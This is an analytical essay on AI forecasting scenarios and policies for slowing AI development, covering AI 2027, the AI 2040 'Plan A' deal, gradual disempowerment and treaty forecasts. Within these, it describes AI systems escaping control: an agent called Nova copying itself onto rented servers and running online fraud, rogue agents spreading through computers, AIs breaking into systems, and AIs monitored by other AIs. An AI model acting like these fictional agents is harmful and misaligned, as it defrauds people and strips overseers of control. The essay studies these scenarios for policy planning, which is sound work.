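Lifland partly agrees with Harms. He told AXRP that the group tried to write a more robust slowdown, one that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. They had trouble making any version realistic because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. In the version they published, humanity is luckier than it should expect to be.

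People who wanted a hopeful ending could not find a convincing one, which is useful evidence. But they started from October 2027, after China had stolen a model, the United States had ignored China's request for talks, and OpenBrain's lead had shrunk to two months. Almost any slowdown would look desperate from that position, so their failure is weaker evidence about what governments could achieve if they started a year or two earlier. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a plan for a slowdown lasting perhaps a decade, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as their recommendation.

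Harms's criticism also does not amount to a claim that transformative AI is inevitable. He calls the race ending the only realistic path presented, which leaves open other paths that were not presented. In the same essay, he says there is a decent chance that transformative AI is still decades away. He thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI, and that people should therefore push hard to slow AI down.

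### Restraint and the most likely next step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, repeatedly asking "what would happen next". This keeps each step plausible but can leave out events that are unlikely in any one month yet likely over several years.

Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 per cent chance each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will leave it out. But over the 30 months from April 2025, when the scenario appeared, to the vote in October 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. Lifland says the group tried to allow for this and probably should have included more surprises.

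Serious restraint could be an event of this kind. An accident, a new law or a president's change of mind might each be unlikely next month. But if together they had a constant 3 per cent chance each month of causing a real slowdown, one would more likely than not occur before the vote. A story that always followed the most likely next step would still include no slowdown and would show racing continuing until the last moment. The real monthly chance might be much lower, and nobody has measured it.

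Harms compares the method to planning a building project by imagining that every step goes normally. He thinks surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, and he lists firm regulation among the possible causes of delay. Anyone who writes a single story about the future faces a difficulty here, because adding a particular surprise would make the story more realistic in its general character, but that surprise would probably never happen.

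Having only two endings may also hide other options. Shortly before the vote, China joins other countries in demanding a pause, so the president could offer to stop if China does. The committee's more cautious members could shut Agent-4 down while diplomats found out whether China meant it. In the story, opponents of a slowdown dismiss a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely, and neither ending shows whether they are right.

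Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they never presented the two endings as the only possibilities. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might go, and explored many other branches. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland says they added the second ending partly so readers would not think they were too confident in the first.

AI 2027's focus on racing is defensible. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it presents the race ending as more likely. A forecaster who expects companies to race should depict a race, even if that makes restraint look unpopular or weak. Changing the forecast to encourage better behaviour would mislead everyone who relied on it.

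The better defence of this detail is that it shows where people could act differently. The general claim that "competition will prevent a pause" gives readers little idea of what to change. In *AI 2027*, stronger security would have prevented the theft and preserved a longer lead, better tests might have given the committee proof, and talks begun before August would have had more time to produce a treaty. Governments and companies can prepare all three, whether or not they expect the story to come true.

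Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar use of forecasts, comparing planning for AGI to planning for a war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on its probability. *AI 2027* can likewise be useful for planning without being the most likely future. But planners who prepared only for the race it describes would be badly placed to use an unexpected chance for an agreement.

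### How the forecast has held up

The group always regarded its dates as uncertain. When it published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, but its members' median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent after getting more data.

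Their forecasts then moved closer to the original dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

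Until August 2026, readers could not tell whether the group's forecast dates accounted for restraint. Lifland and colleagues then admitted that their supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, though some of the group had been assuming no such slowdowns. They decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

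The political part of the scenario has matched events less well. Its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", describes the Chinese government merging AI research and directing most new chips to one huge site. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this did not seem to have happened. They had been about right on the size of China's lag, but the government-led race that drives much of the later story had not begun.

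The scenario's account of 2026 also includes nothing like OpenAI's two-week training pause or company leaders' calls to slow down. Both were small compared with the pace of development, and a short story has to leave most things out. Still, the forecasters have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than people's responses to AI.

### Scenarios without a moment of decision

Some writers expect people to lose control without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, governments have less reason to care what citizens want. Competition drives this scenario too, because a company or country that keeps people in important roles may lose to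 one that replaces them.

As Jedlička summarises the scenario, AI simultaneously takes over work and business decisions, floods culture with its own material, and runs a state in which citizens no longer take a meaningful part. Each change makes the others harder to resist, until people can't reverse them.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario follows a similar course but has different causes. She describes a "perfect storm" of manipulation, cyberattacks, biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would destroy society alone, but together they weaken it until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

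In these scenarios, millions of people make small decisions, such as replacing an employee or letting an AI draft a regulation, and each decision may be reasonable. No committee votes on the overall course, nobody has a lead they could use to slow down, and there is no memo to leak. Restraint would require people to recognise a slow trend and act together before it became irreversible.

Jedlička objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. In his view they describe societies heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although technological disruption has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals who may lose work to AI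 could organise better than earlier workers did.

A simple calculation illustrates how much such resistance could matter. Suppose the harm from AI starts at 1 and grows by 20 per cent a year because each problem worsens the others. After ten years it reaches 6.2. If people resist more strongly as the harm grows, each year removing a tenth of the square of its current level, it never exceeds 2. But if the harm becomes irreversible at 1.5, resistance only delays that point from the third year to the sixth.

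Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply to part of this criticism. The screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI because studios still needed writers. If AI makes workers unnecessary, a strike loses its force. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues also expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to be able to contain a revolt. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived, and he doesn't estimate how likely resistance to AI is to succeed.

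But people keep this power until they become unnecessary, and they can use it in the meantime. A scenario that skips the years of strikes, elections and lawsuits assumes that all of them fail. Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of companies to produce different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide drift less likely. He also describes a break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". It could lead to restraint, or to violent conflict between people who depend on AI companies and people who have lost their livelihoods.

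Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual scenarios because it includes conflict between countries. It also includes public anger, which helps to create the Oversight Committee. But the technology moves much faster than the politics. In the slowdown ending, most American voters want AI development to stop in March 2028, but superintelligence arrives in April, before the presidential election in November.

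## A scenario built around a negotiated slowdown: AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the scenario's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They call the deal Plan A and describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". They give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

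### Testing a policy by writing it out

The group wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For *AI 2040*, it first chose a policy, then described, year by year, a world in which that policy works. More than a dozen supplements cover topics such as inspections, economic growth and secret projects. Kokotajlo explained the method, "scenario scrutiny", on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

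The method is meant to show where a policy would fail. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic, reports that the group often wrote up an idea they liked, then found that it contradicted another part of the story and had to choose between the two.

The plan's odder features come from a series of conflicts between its aims. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains them. If companies publish their research, outsiders can check whether it is safe, but a secret project can copy it. The plan therefore favours getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better methods, because inspectors can guard chips but not ideas. Larger runs need more chips, which would make a later race faster if the deal collapsed, so the countries also need a way to destroy them. A short paper in favour of open research could easily have left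 out these later problems.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story is written so that American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. The scenario can therefore help show what might go wrong if a president tried Plan A, but it can't show that any president will be willing to try it.

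Krier objects that scenarios like this mix what would happen with what ought to happen, and that so much detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. The group admit they wish they had separated the two better, but reply that most policy papers avoid the problem only by making no real claims about the future. That reply seems fair, but a scenario can be consistent and still be wrong about how China would respond.

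### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI is the main issue of the 2028 American election. The new president can choose among five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets its companies race |
| C ("burn the lead") | Regulates them, but slows them by no more than a few months so that China stays behind |
| B | Follows Plan C and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps through sabotage |
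| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down and open up research |
| S ("shut it all down") | Makes a deal to stop development altogether |

The group also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. In these, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance with a deal, which it does allow under Plan A.

The two governments reach their deal in 2029 and start by declaring their computing power. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, find most of the old ones in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and trace the rest through customer records. The group expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, and until it is ready, companies stop training new models but keep running existing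 ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a rule of "total research transparency", which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the plan's main mechanism. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but keep model weights and customers' conversations private. Each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them. If another government dislikes what it sees, the two negotiate.

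Openness also helps secret projects, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* tries to estimate how much. With full publication, a secret project could use about 38 per cent of the progress in AI capabilities, while outsiders would see 90 per cent of the information that matters for decisions about safety. With the tightest secrecy, the project would get only 7 per cent, but outsiders would see practically nothing. These are one person's rough guesses, but they show how much progress the plan would give away so that more people can spot a danger.

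America puts its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada, where neither country can defend them. If the deal collapses, each side would rather destroy its own machines than let its rival capture them. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that both would return to roughly their old positions if it collapsed. Carlsmith has a similar idea of building data centres in places that are easy to attack, but in AI 2040 the owner, not the rival, would destroy them.

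In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI about as capable as the top human experts. Because they don't assume that these systems are trustworthy, guards keep them inside secure data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do, and testers keep trying to break the defences. Vast numbers of the AIs work on alignment. When the research is good enough, which the scenario puts at about 2040, governments give AI systems control over certain decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that this last step comes quickly only to suit the story, and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

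Even with the negotiated slowdown, change in the scenario is fast. Economic output grows by about 85 per cent in one year in the early 2030s, and governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. Even if all this goes to plan, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Plan S, the full halt

The MIRI draft treaty is a detailed version of what Plan S would require. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up useful AI as well as America's technological lead. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a halt, but argues that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and then the race would begin again.

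One reason is political. A member of the group estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be 6.7 per cent a year, and the deal would have a one in eight chance of surviving for thirty years. Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026. The START treaties suggest that rivals can keep an agreement for much longer than ten years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer still. The 50 per cent estimate is a judgement, and these precedents can neither confirm nor refute it.

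Secret projects are another reason. The group calculate that if China hid the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed, it would need more than a decade to reach a runaway takeoff. A hidden project is more dangerous during a full halt, because everyone else's AI stands still while it catches up. Such projects also become harder to find as training gets cheaper.

All of these dangers threaten Plan A too. AI 2040 responds that countries should use the years they have to build AI that can help with alignment, so that they are better prepared if the deal fails. Its authors would prefer Plan S if they thought the deal was stable and that more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it. Their favourite version of Plan S also stops AI development for only several years, until the world has agreed how to continue, so the two plans differ mainly in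 how soon training resumes.

### How long a slowdown should last

A delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people go on dying in the meantime, and some of them might have been saved by it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

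(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait, what matters is how fast the danger falls. In a simple version, let P be the present chance of catastrophe and m the chance of dying in any one year while waiting, and assume that success would end that risk. Another year's delay is then worthwhile roughly as long as

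yearly fall in P > m × (1 − P)

The right-hand side includes 1 − P because someone who dies waiting loses only a chance of reaching the good outcome.

Carlsmith puts m at 0.75 per cent for individuals, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation he uses 0.1 per cent, a rough allowance for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that superintelligence might remove. He concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

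Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent, and safety research halves it either every two years or every five. The formula then gives these delays:

| Yearly risk while waiting | Risk halves every 2 years | Risk halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average for people alive today) | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's figure for individuals) | 6.5 years | 9.8 years |
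| 0.1% (Carlsmith's figure for civilisation) | 12.2 years | 24.0 years |

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years of life. The current rate is much lower because the world's population is fairly young. At Bostrom's rate, about 22 per cent of people would die during a ten-year delay and lose their chance to benefit, compared with about 7 per cent at the current rate. His model therefore overstates how many people would lose that chance during a short delay.

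Bostrom's calculations, which allow for people caring less about the distant future and more about a better life, usually give delays of less than ten years. The delays are longer when the initial danger is high, but very slow safety progress can shorten them because waiting then does little to reduce the risk. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can study AGI itself. In his models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also puts its longest pause at about the level of AGI, but it slows the progress towards AGI as well.

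The largest difference in the table comes from whose interests are counted. Carlsmith regards leaving out future generations as a glaring moral omission. Bostrom doesn't claim that they are unimportant, and he says in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that finding the best timing all things considered requires taking other factors into account. Not everyone alive today favors acceleration, either. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most. But in *Full speed ahead* he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

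A ten-year slowdown is reasonable under some plausible estimates and too long or too short under others, so anyone who plans one should be ready to change its length as events unfold. The case for delay weakens if safety research stalls or bioweapons make waiting more dangerous, and strengthens if ordinary medicine starts to slow ageing. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who demand something like a formal proof of safety before AI development can resume, because every further year of waiting has downsides.

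How people use a slowdown may matter more than how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future. It gives a crude ten-year slowdown, in which governments cap compute without exempting safety research, a 50 per cent chance, and no slowdown 20 per cent. These are personal estimates by someone who helped design the plan, so they are weak evidence that Plan A is nearly twice as good as the crude slowdown. But they make sense of the claim that five good years could be worth more than ten bad ones. Timing may matter too, since researchers who had paused before the transformer was invented might have had to throw away most of what they learned.

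### The computing power built up under the deal

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model was a forerunner of the group's own, thinks Plan A could make a failed deal far more dangerous than no deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to holding back a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would last a year if the race began in 2030 would therefore last about two weeks if it began in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast), and less than a day if it began in 2040 (about 5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

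Destroying the new chips would solve this if the countries actually did it. Davidson doubts they could detect cheating and respond quickly enough, since even a few days' delay might be fatal, but his main worry is that they would choose not to respond. If the United States cheated, China would not destroy American data centres for fear of losing its own, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

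China would also weaken its position by carrying out the threat. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. If only the reserves in cold storage survived, the United States would have 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

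The co-author defends the locations by arguing that they make destruction quick and bloodless. American troops can't hold Mongolia against China, so they would wreck the machines on the way out, and neither country would need to drop a bomb. This is a good answer to the worry about how to destroy the chips, but not to Davidson's question about who would give the order when doing so would ruin the economy and the evidence of cheating might be disputed. He suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, but then a false alarm could set off the destruction with nobody able to stop it.

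Davidson leans towards doing the reverse of Plan A at first, which means building no more chips or factories and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Better methods leak more easily to secret projects, and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. But a country can add chips later if it needs them, and would find it very hard to give them up once it had them. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall, and isn't sure which approach is safer. The group itself thinks a slowdown is about as likely as not to break down or degrade within ten years, so what happens after a breakdown deserves at least as much attention as what happens if all goes well.

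### Political will and human judgement

*AI 2040* begins with a government that already wants what its authors want. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a president would connect AI with China as the scenario requires, since politicians tend to treat them as separate issues. The reader thought angry voters might be more likely to push a government to take over the AI companies, an option the scenario leaves out.

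China's consent is also uncertain. The group expects China to accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, replies that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not see an American lead of about eight months in AI as a threat. One of the scenario's authors answers that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead will always be harder to persuade.

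The group generally replies that a plan can be useful before anyone is ready to adopt it. Alexander expects political change to come in a crisis, when governments reach for whatever plausible plan already exists. He also calls Plan A a floor, meaning that people should ask any politician with a different AI policy whether it would turn out at least as well. The co-author estimates that a great future has a 95 per cent chance under Plan A and a 20 per cent chance without a slowdown. On those figures, raising the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would raise the overall chance of a great future by 7.5 points. If governments managed only the crude version, the gain would be 3 points.

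Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. This approach needs only one government's agreement to start, but it gives up some bargaining power, since China could wait to see how far the United States would slow down without Chinese concessions.

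Even governments willing to slow down would have to decide what the evidence means. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Two countries that could wreck each other's economies would surely want to know the procedure before they signed. The author who replied had no better procedure to offer, but thought even an improvised arrangement would be safer than the current race.

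Research transparency gives everyone the same facts, but it doesn't make anyone act on them. The scenario's appendix on failures describes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, officials who approve a system because they want their project to succeed, and a leader who scales ahead and dares the world to respond. In each case people have the warning and explain it away. The group hopes that outside scientists and trustworthy AI advisers would make this harder. They probably would, but officials who ignore human experts can also ignore AI advisers.

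The monitoring creates a danger because inspectors would need physical access to the data centres through which most of the economy runs, and a government could use that access to read what its citizens ask their AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison with a global panopticon, since the aim is to know where the chips are. That describes the aim fairly, but critics worry about how a later government might use the equipment. The author who replied to them said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if far more AI use were private.

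### If AI progress is slower

AI 2040 says little about what governments should do if AI improves more slowly than the scenario projects. Alexander concedes that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive inventions, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. Recent results support Kokotajlo, who replies that people have predicted for years that deep learning would hit a wall, and that each obstacle they named was overcome within a couple of years.

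Still, the plan depends on when highly capable AI arrives, and a later arrival deserves its own scenario. The plan's safety research relies on AI as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s. If that took until 2045, the deal would have to survive an extra decade before the most useful research could start. At the breakdown rate the group itself uses, the deal would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty years. Slower progress would give people more time to prepare, but it would make the deal much more likely to end before it achieved its purpose.

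### Where the plan ends

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti complains that *AI 2040* delays superintelligence without questioning whether anyone should build it. The story ends with humans "passing the torch" to AI. He thinks people who assume superintelligence is inevitable look for a way to make it go well and never seriously consider that there may not be one. He argues that if superintelligence would ruin humanity, people should simply prevent it.

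The group chose this ending because they think a ban would eventually fail, aligned AI could bring enormous benefits, and AI in charge of the most dangerous decisions could stop a coup or a nuclear war. Human leaders in each country would still make ordinary policy. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the plan doesn't commit anyone to superintelligence in 2040.

But part of Borretti's objection applies well before then. He argues that economically useless people end up powerless, whatever the law says. In the scenario, most Americans have lost their jobs by 2036, while AI is still only as capable as the best human experts. They live on a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The group try to protect them by spreading AI among many companies and countries and by letting the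 public see how each system is trained. Whether that would be enough depends on governments continuing to pay people they no longer need, which a longer pause before superintelligence wouldn't change.

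## Ways of writing restraint into forecasts and scenarios

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each follow one main course of events, so they show restraint failing or succeeding but not how likely either is. Some forecasters instead cover a wider range of outcomes with much less narrative detail, while others try to quantify human choices.

### Scenarios sorted by political response

One option is to write several futures that differ in what governments do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four, which they put together partly from other people's proposals:

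- **Light-Touch:** companies carry on with little government involvement.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** rival countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and eventually use them.

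The paper rates each future for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and permanent bad government. It rates the national project as high risk for all of them except misuse, and the halt as low risk for all except bad government, which it rates as medium.

Barnett and Scher also draw a tree showing how one future could turn into another. For example, a threat of sabotage depends on monitoring much like what a halt would need. The tree is probably the most useful part, because it shows that governments could arrive at a halt from several starting points. They also doubted that Light-Touch could last, since governments would step in once AI affected national security. The American export controls of June 2026 are an early sign that Barnett and Scher were right.

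The ratings are harder to use, since they are the judgement of two people who openly favour a halt. The table lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but its low risk ratings seem to apply to a halt that works. A halt that collapsed after five years and left the world with far more chips might deserve a rating closer to that of the national project.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios more mechanically. Its staff listed 25 developments that could shape the future of AI, kept nine that mattered to policymakers and were fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would adopt binding limits on the most powerful models.

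Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The staff threw out combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised these using comments from 20 experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each.

In the scenario "Diplomacy", an AI agent named Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through online fraud, before its developer and the US military shut it down. The president asks companies to pause releases, but development has resumed by mid-2028. In February 2029 the most cautious American developer says it can't make its newest model safe to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.

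The two leaders don't trust each other enough for that. Instead, they agree to ban their companies from releasing stronger models to the public, which each side can check, but let internal development continue. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty in 2031. In the other, "Unstable Pause", outside safety researchers can't study the strongest models because nobody may release them. In July 2031, a company's chief executive urges a new president to reconsider the ban, and the president allows a twelve-month pilot. China does the same within days, and the two countries are competing again.

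The yes-or-no question about a treaty would count the 2029 agreement as a "no", because only two countries join and development continues, even though the agreement shapes the rest of the scenario. The think tank left public backlash off its final list because it considered backlash a cause of other developments, including a treaty. This keeps the list short, but the list then covers whether a treaty exists and not what led to it.

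Events in 2026 have looked much like the start of "Diplomacy". OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, company leaders called for a slowdown, and the White House announced moves towards a hotline with China like the one in the story. However, a set with ten endings has many more chances to resemble real events than a single timeline. The think tank chose not to give likelihoods, so nobody can score the set's accuracy.

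Readers also can't treat the number of endings that include a limit as the odds of one. The staff left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Scenario sets like this also go out of date quickly. The UK government developed its first one in 2023, published it in April 2025 and issued a new one in June 2026.

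### Baselines and policies in climate research

The think tank based its approach partly on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses in its reports. These are five stories about population, economic growth and cooperation up to 2100. For each story, modellers first estimate baseline emissions, assuming governments adopt no new climate policies. They then add policies strict enough to keep warming below various levels, so readers can compare the same world with and without restraint.

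Some combinations are impossible. In the scenario with suspicious, nationalist countries, none of the models could limit warming to about two degrees. Including policy is more informative than leaving it out, because it shows conditions under which restraint fails.

An AI forecaster could do something similar by assuming one rate of technical progress and working out three cases: no limits, a compute cap from 2028, and a cap that collapses in 2033. Most of the forecasts discussed earlier give only the first. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current trends persist. They mention that regulation could interrupt these trends but don't work out that case, so readers have to remember that the result is a baseline.

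Climate researchers found that readers often mistake a scenario for a prediction. In 2011 modellers published RCP8.5, a pathway in which emissions rise enough to warm the world by more than four degrees by 2100. They meant it as a high-end case, and it required coal use to grow about fivefold. Many later studies and news reports called it "business as usual", so people came to expect it. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome, because doing so made cutting emissions look harder than it was.

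The comparison with AI has limits. RCP8.5 became less plausible partly because clean energy got cheap, whereas AI has mostly advanced faster than recent baselines projected. Climate modellers also have decades of data on how people respond to fuel prices. Nobody has comparable data on how much a compute cap would slow AI, so the gap between an AI baseline and its policy cases would be largely guesswork. Publishing the guess would still be better than leaving readers to assume the gap is zero.

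### Published odds of a treaty

Some forecasters have estimated the chance of restraint directly. By January 2025, 19 people had given forecasts on the Metaculus question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Their combined forecast was a 35 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030, 59 per cent before 2035 and 71 per cent before 2040. These figures would surprise someone who thinks restraint is hopeless, but a treaty that only monitored AI would count, and it might not slow development.

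A few months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* had put the chance that both countries would be in such a treaty at 20 per cent for 2030, 30 per cent for 2035 and 37 per cent for 2040. These figures are only about half the chance of signing.

The gap between the two figures probably has more to do with countries signing treaties and not ratifying them, or with different people answering the two questions, than with forecasters expecting treaties to collapse. A treaty signed before 2030 would have had little time to collapse by then, yet the second figure is already only 57 per cent of the first. By 2040, when more treaties would have had time to fail, it has fallen only to 52 per cent. Both sets of forecasts predate the events of 2026.

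Paired conditional forecasts show how one event might affect another. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1 per cent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 per cent chance if it didn't. The condition came true and no treaty followed. Metaculus then annulled the other forecast, so the 5 per cent estimate can't be checked against an outcome.

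The difference between 1 and 5 per cent is also hard to interpret. Forecasters may have thought that a ban would anger China and so prevent a treaty, or that a ban would be a sign that relations were already too poor for one. Dropping the ban would make a treaty more likely only in the first case.

Annulment is a further problem for forecasts about restraint, because people have little reason to work hard on an estimate that will probably never count. If a treaty has a 35 per cent chance of being signed before 2030, a forecast of AI progress under that treaty has a 65 per cent chance of being annulled. Platforms could reduce the problem by choosing conditions that will soon be settled and could go either way, such as whether Congress passes a particular bill. They could then ask about something measurable, such as the size of the largest training run in the following year.

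### Role-playing exercises

In a role-playing exercise, people have to make the decisions that other methods only describe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that RAND ran four times with different participants. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people were to play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They first had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers.

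Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if AI agents had already spread that far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup communications, quicker ways to analyse AI systems, and a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

RAND designed the exercise to study how officials respond to a crisis, not whether they would agree to slow AI down. But it is relevant to scenarios in which an accident leads to restraint, because a government that blames a rival for the accident might speed up instead. In "Diplomacy", investigators recognise Nova's writing style in a series of online scams, and the political response depends on that discovery. A scenario in which a disaster leads to a pause should explain how officials learn what caused it.

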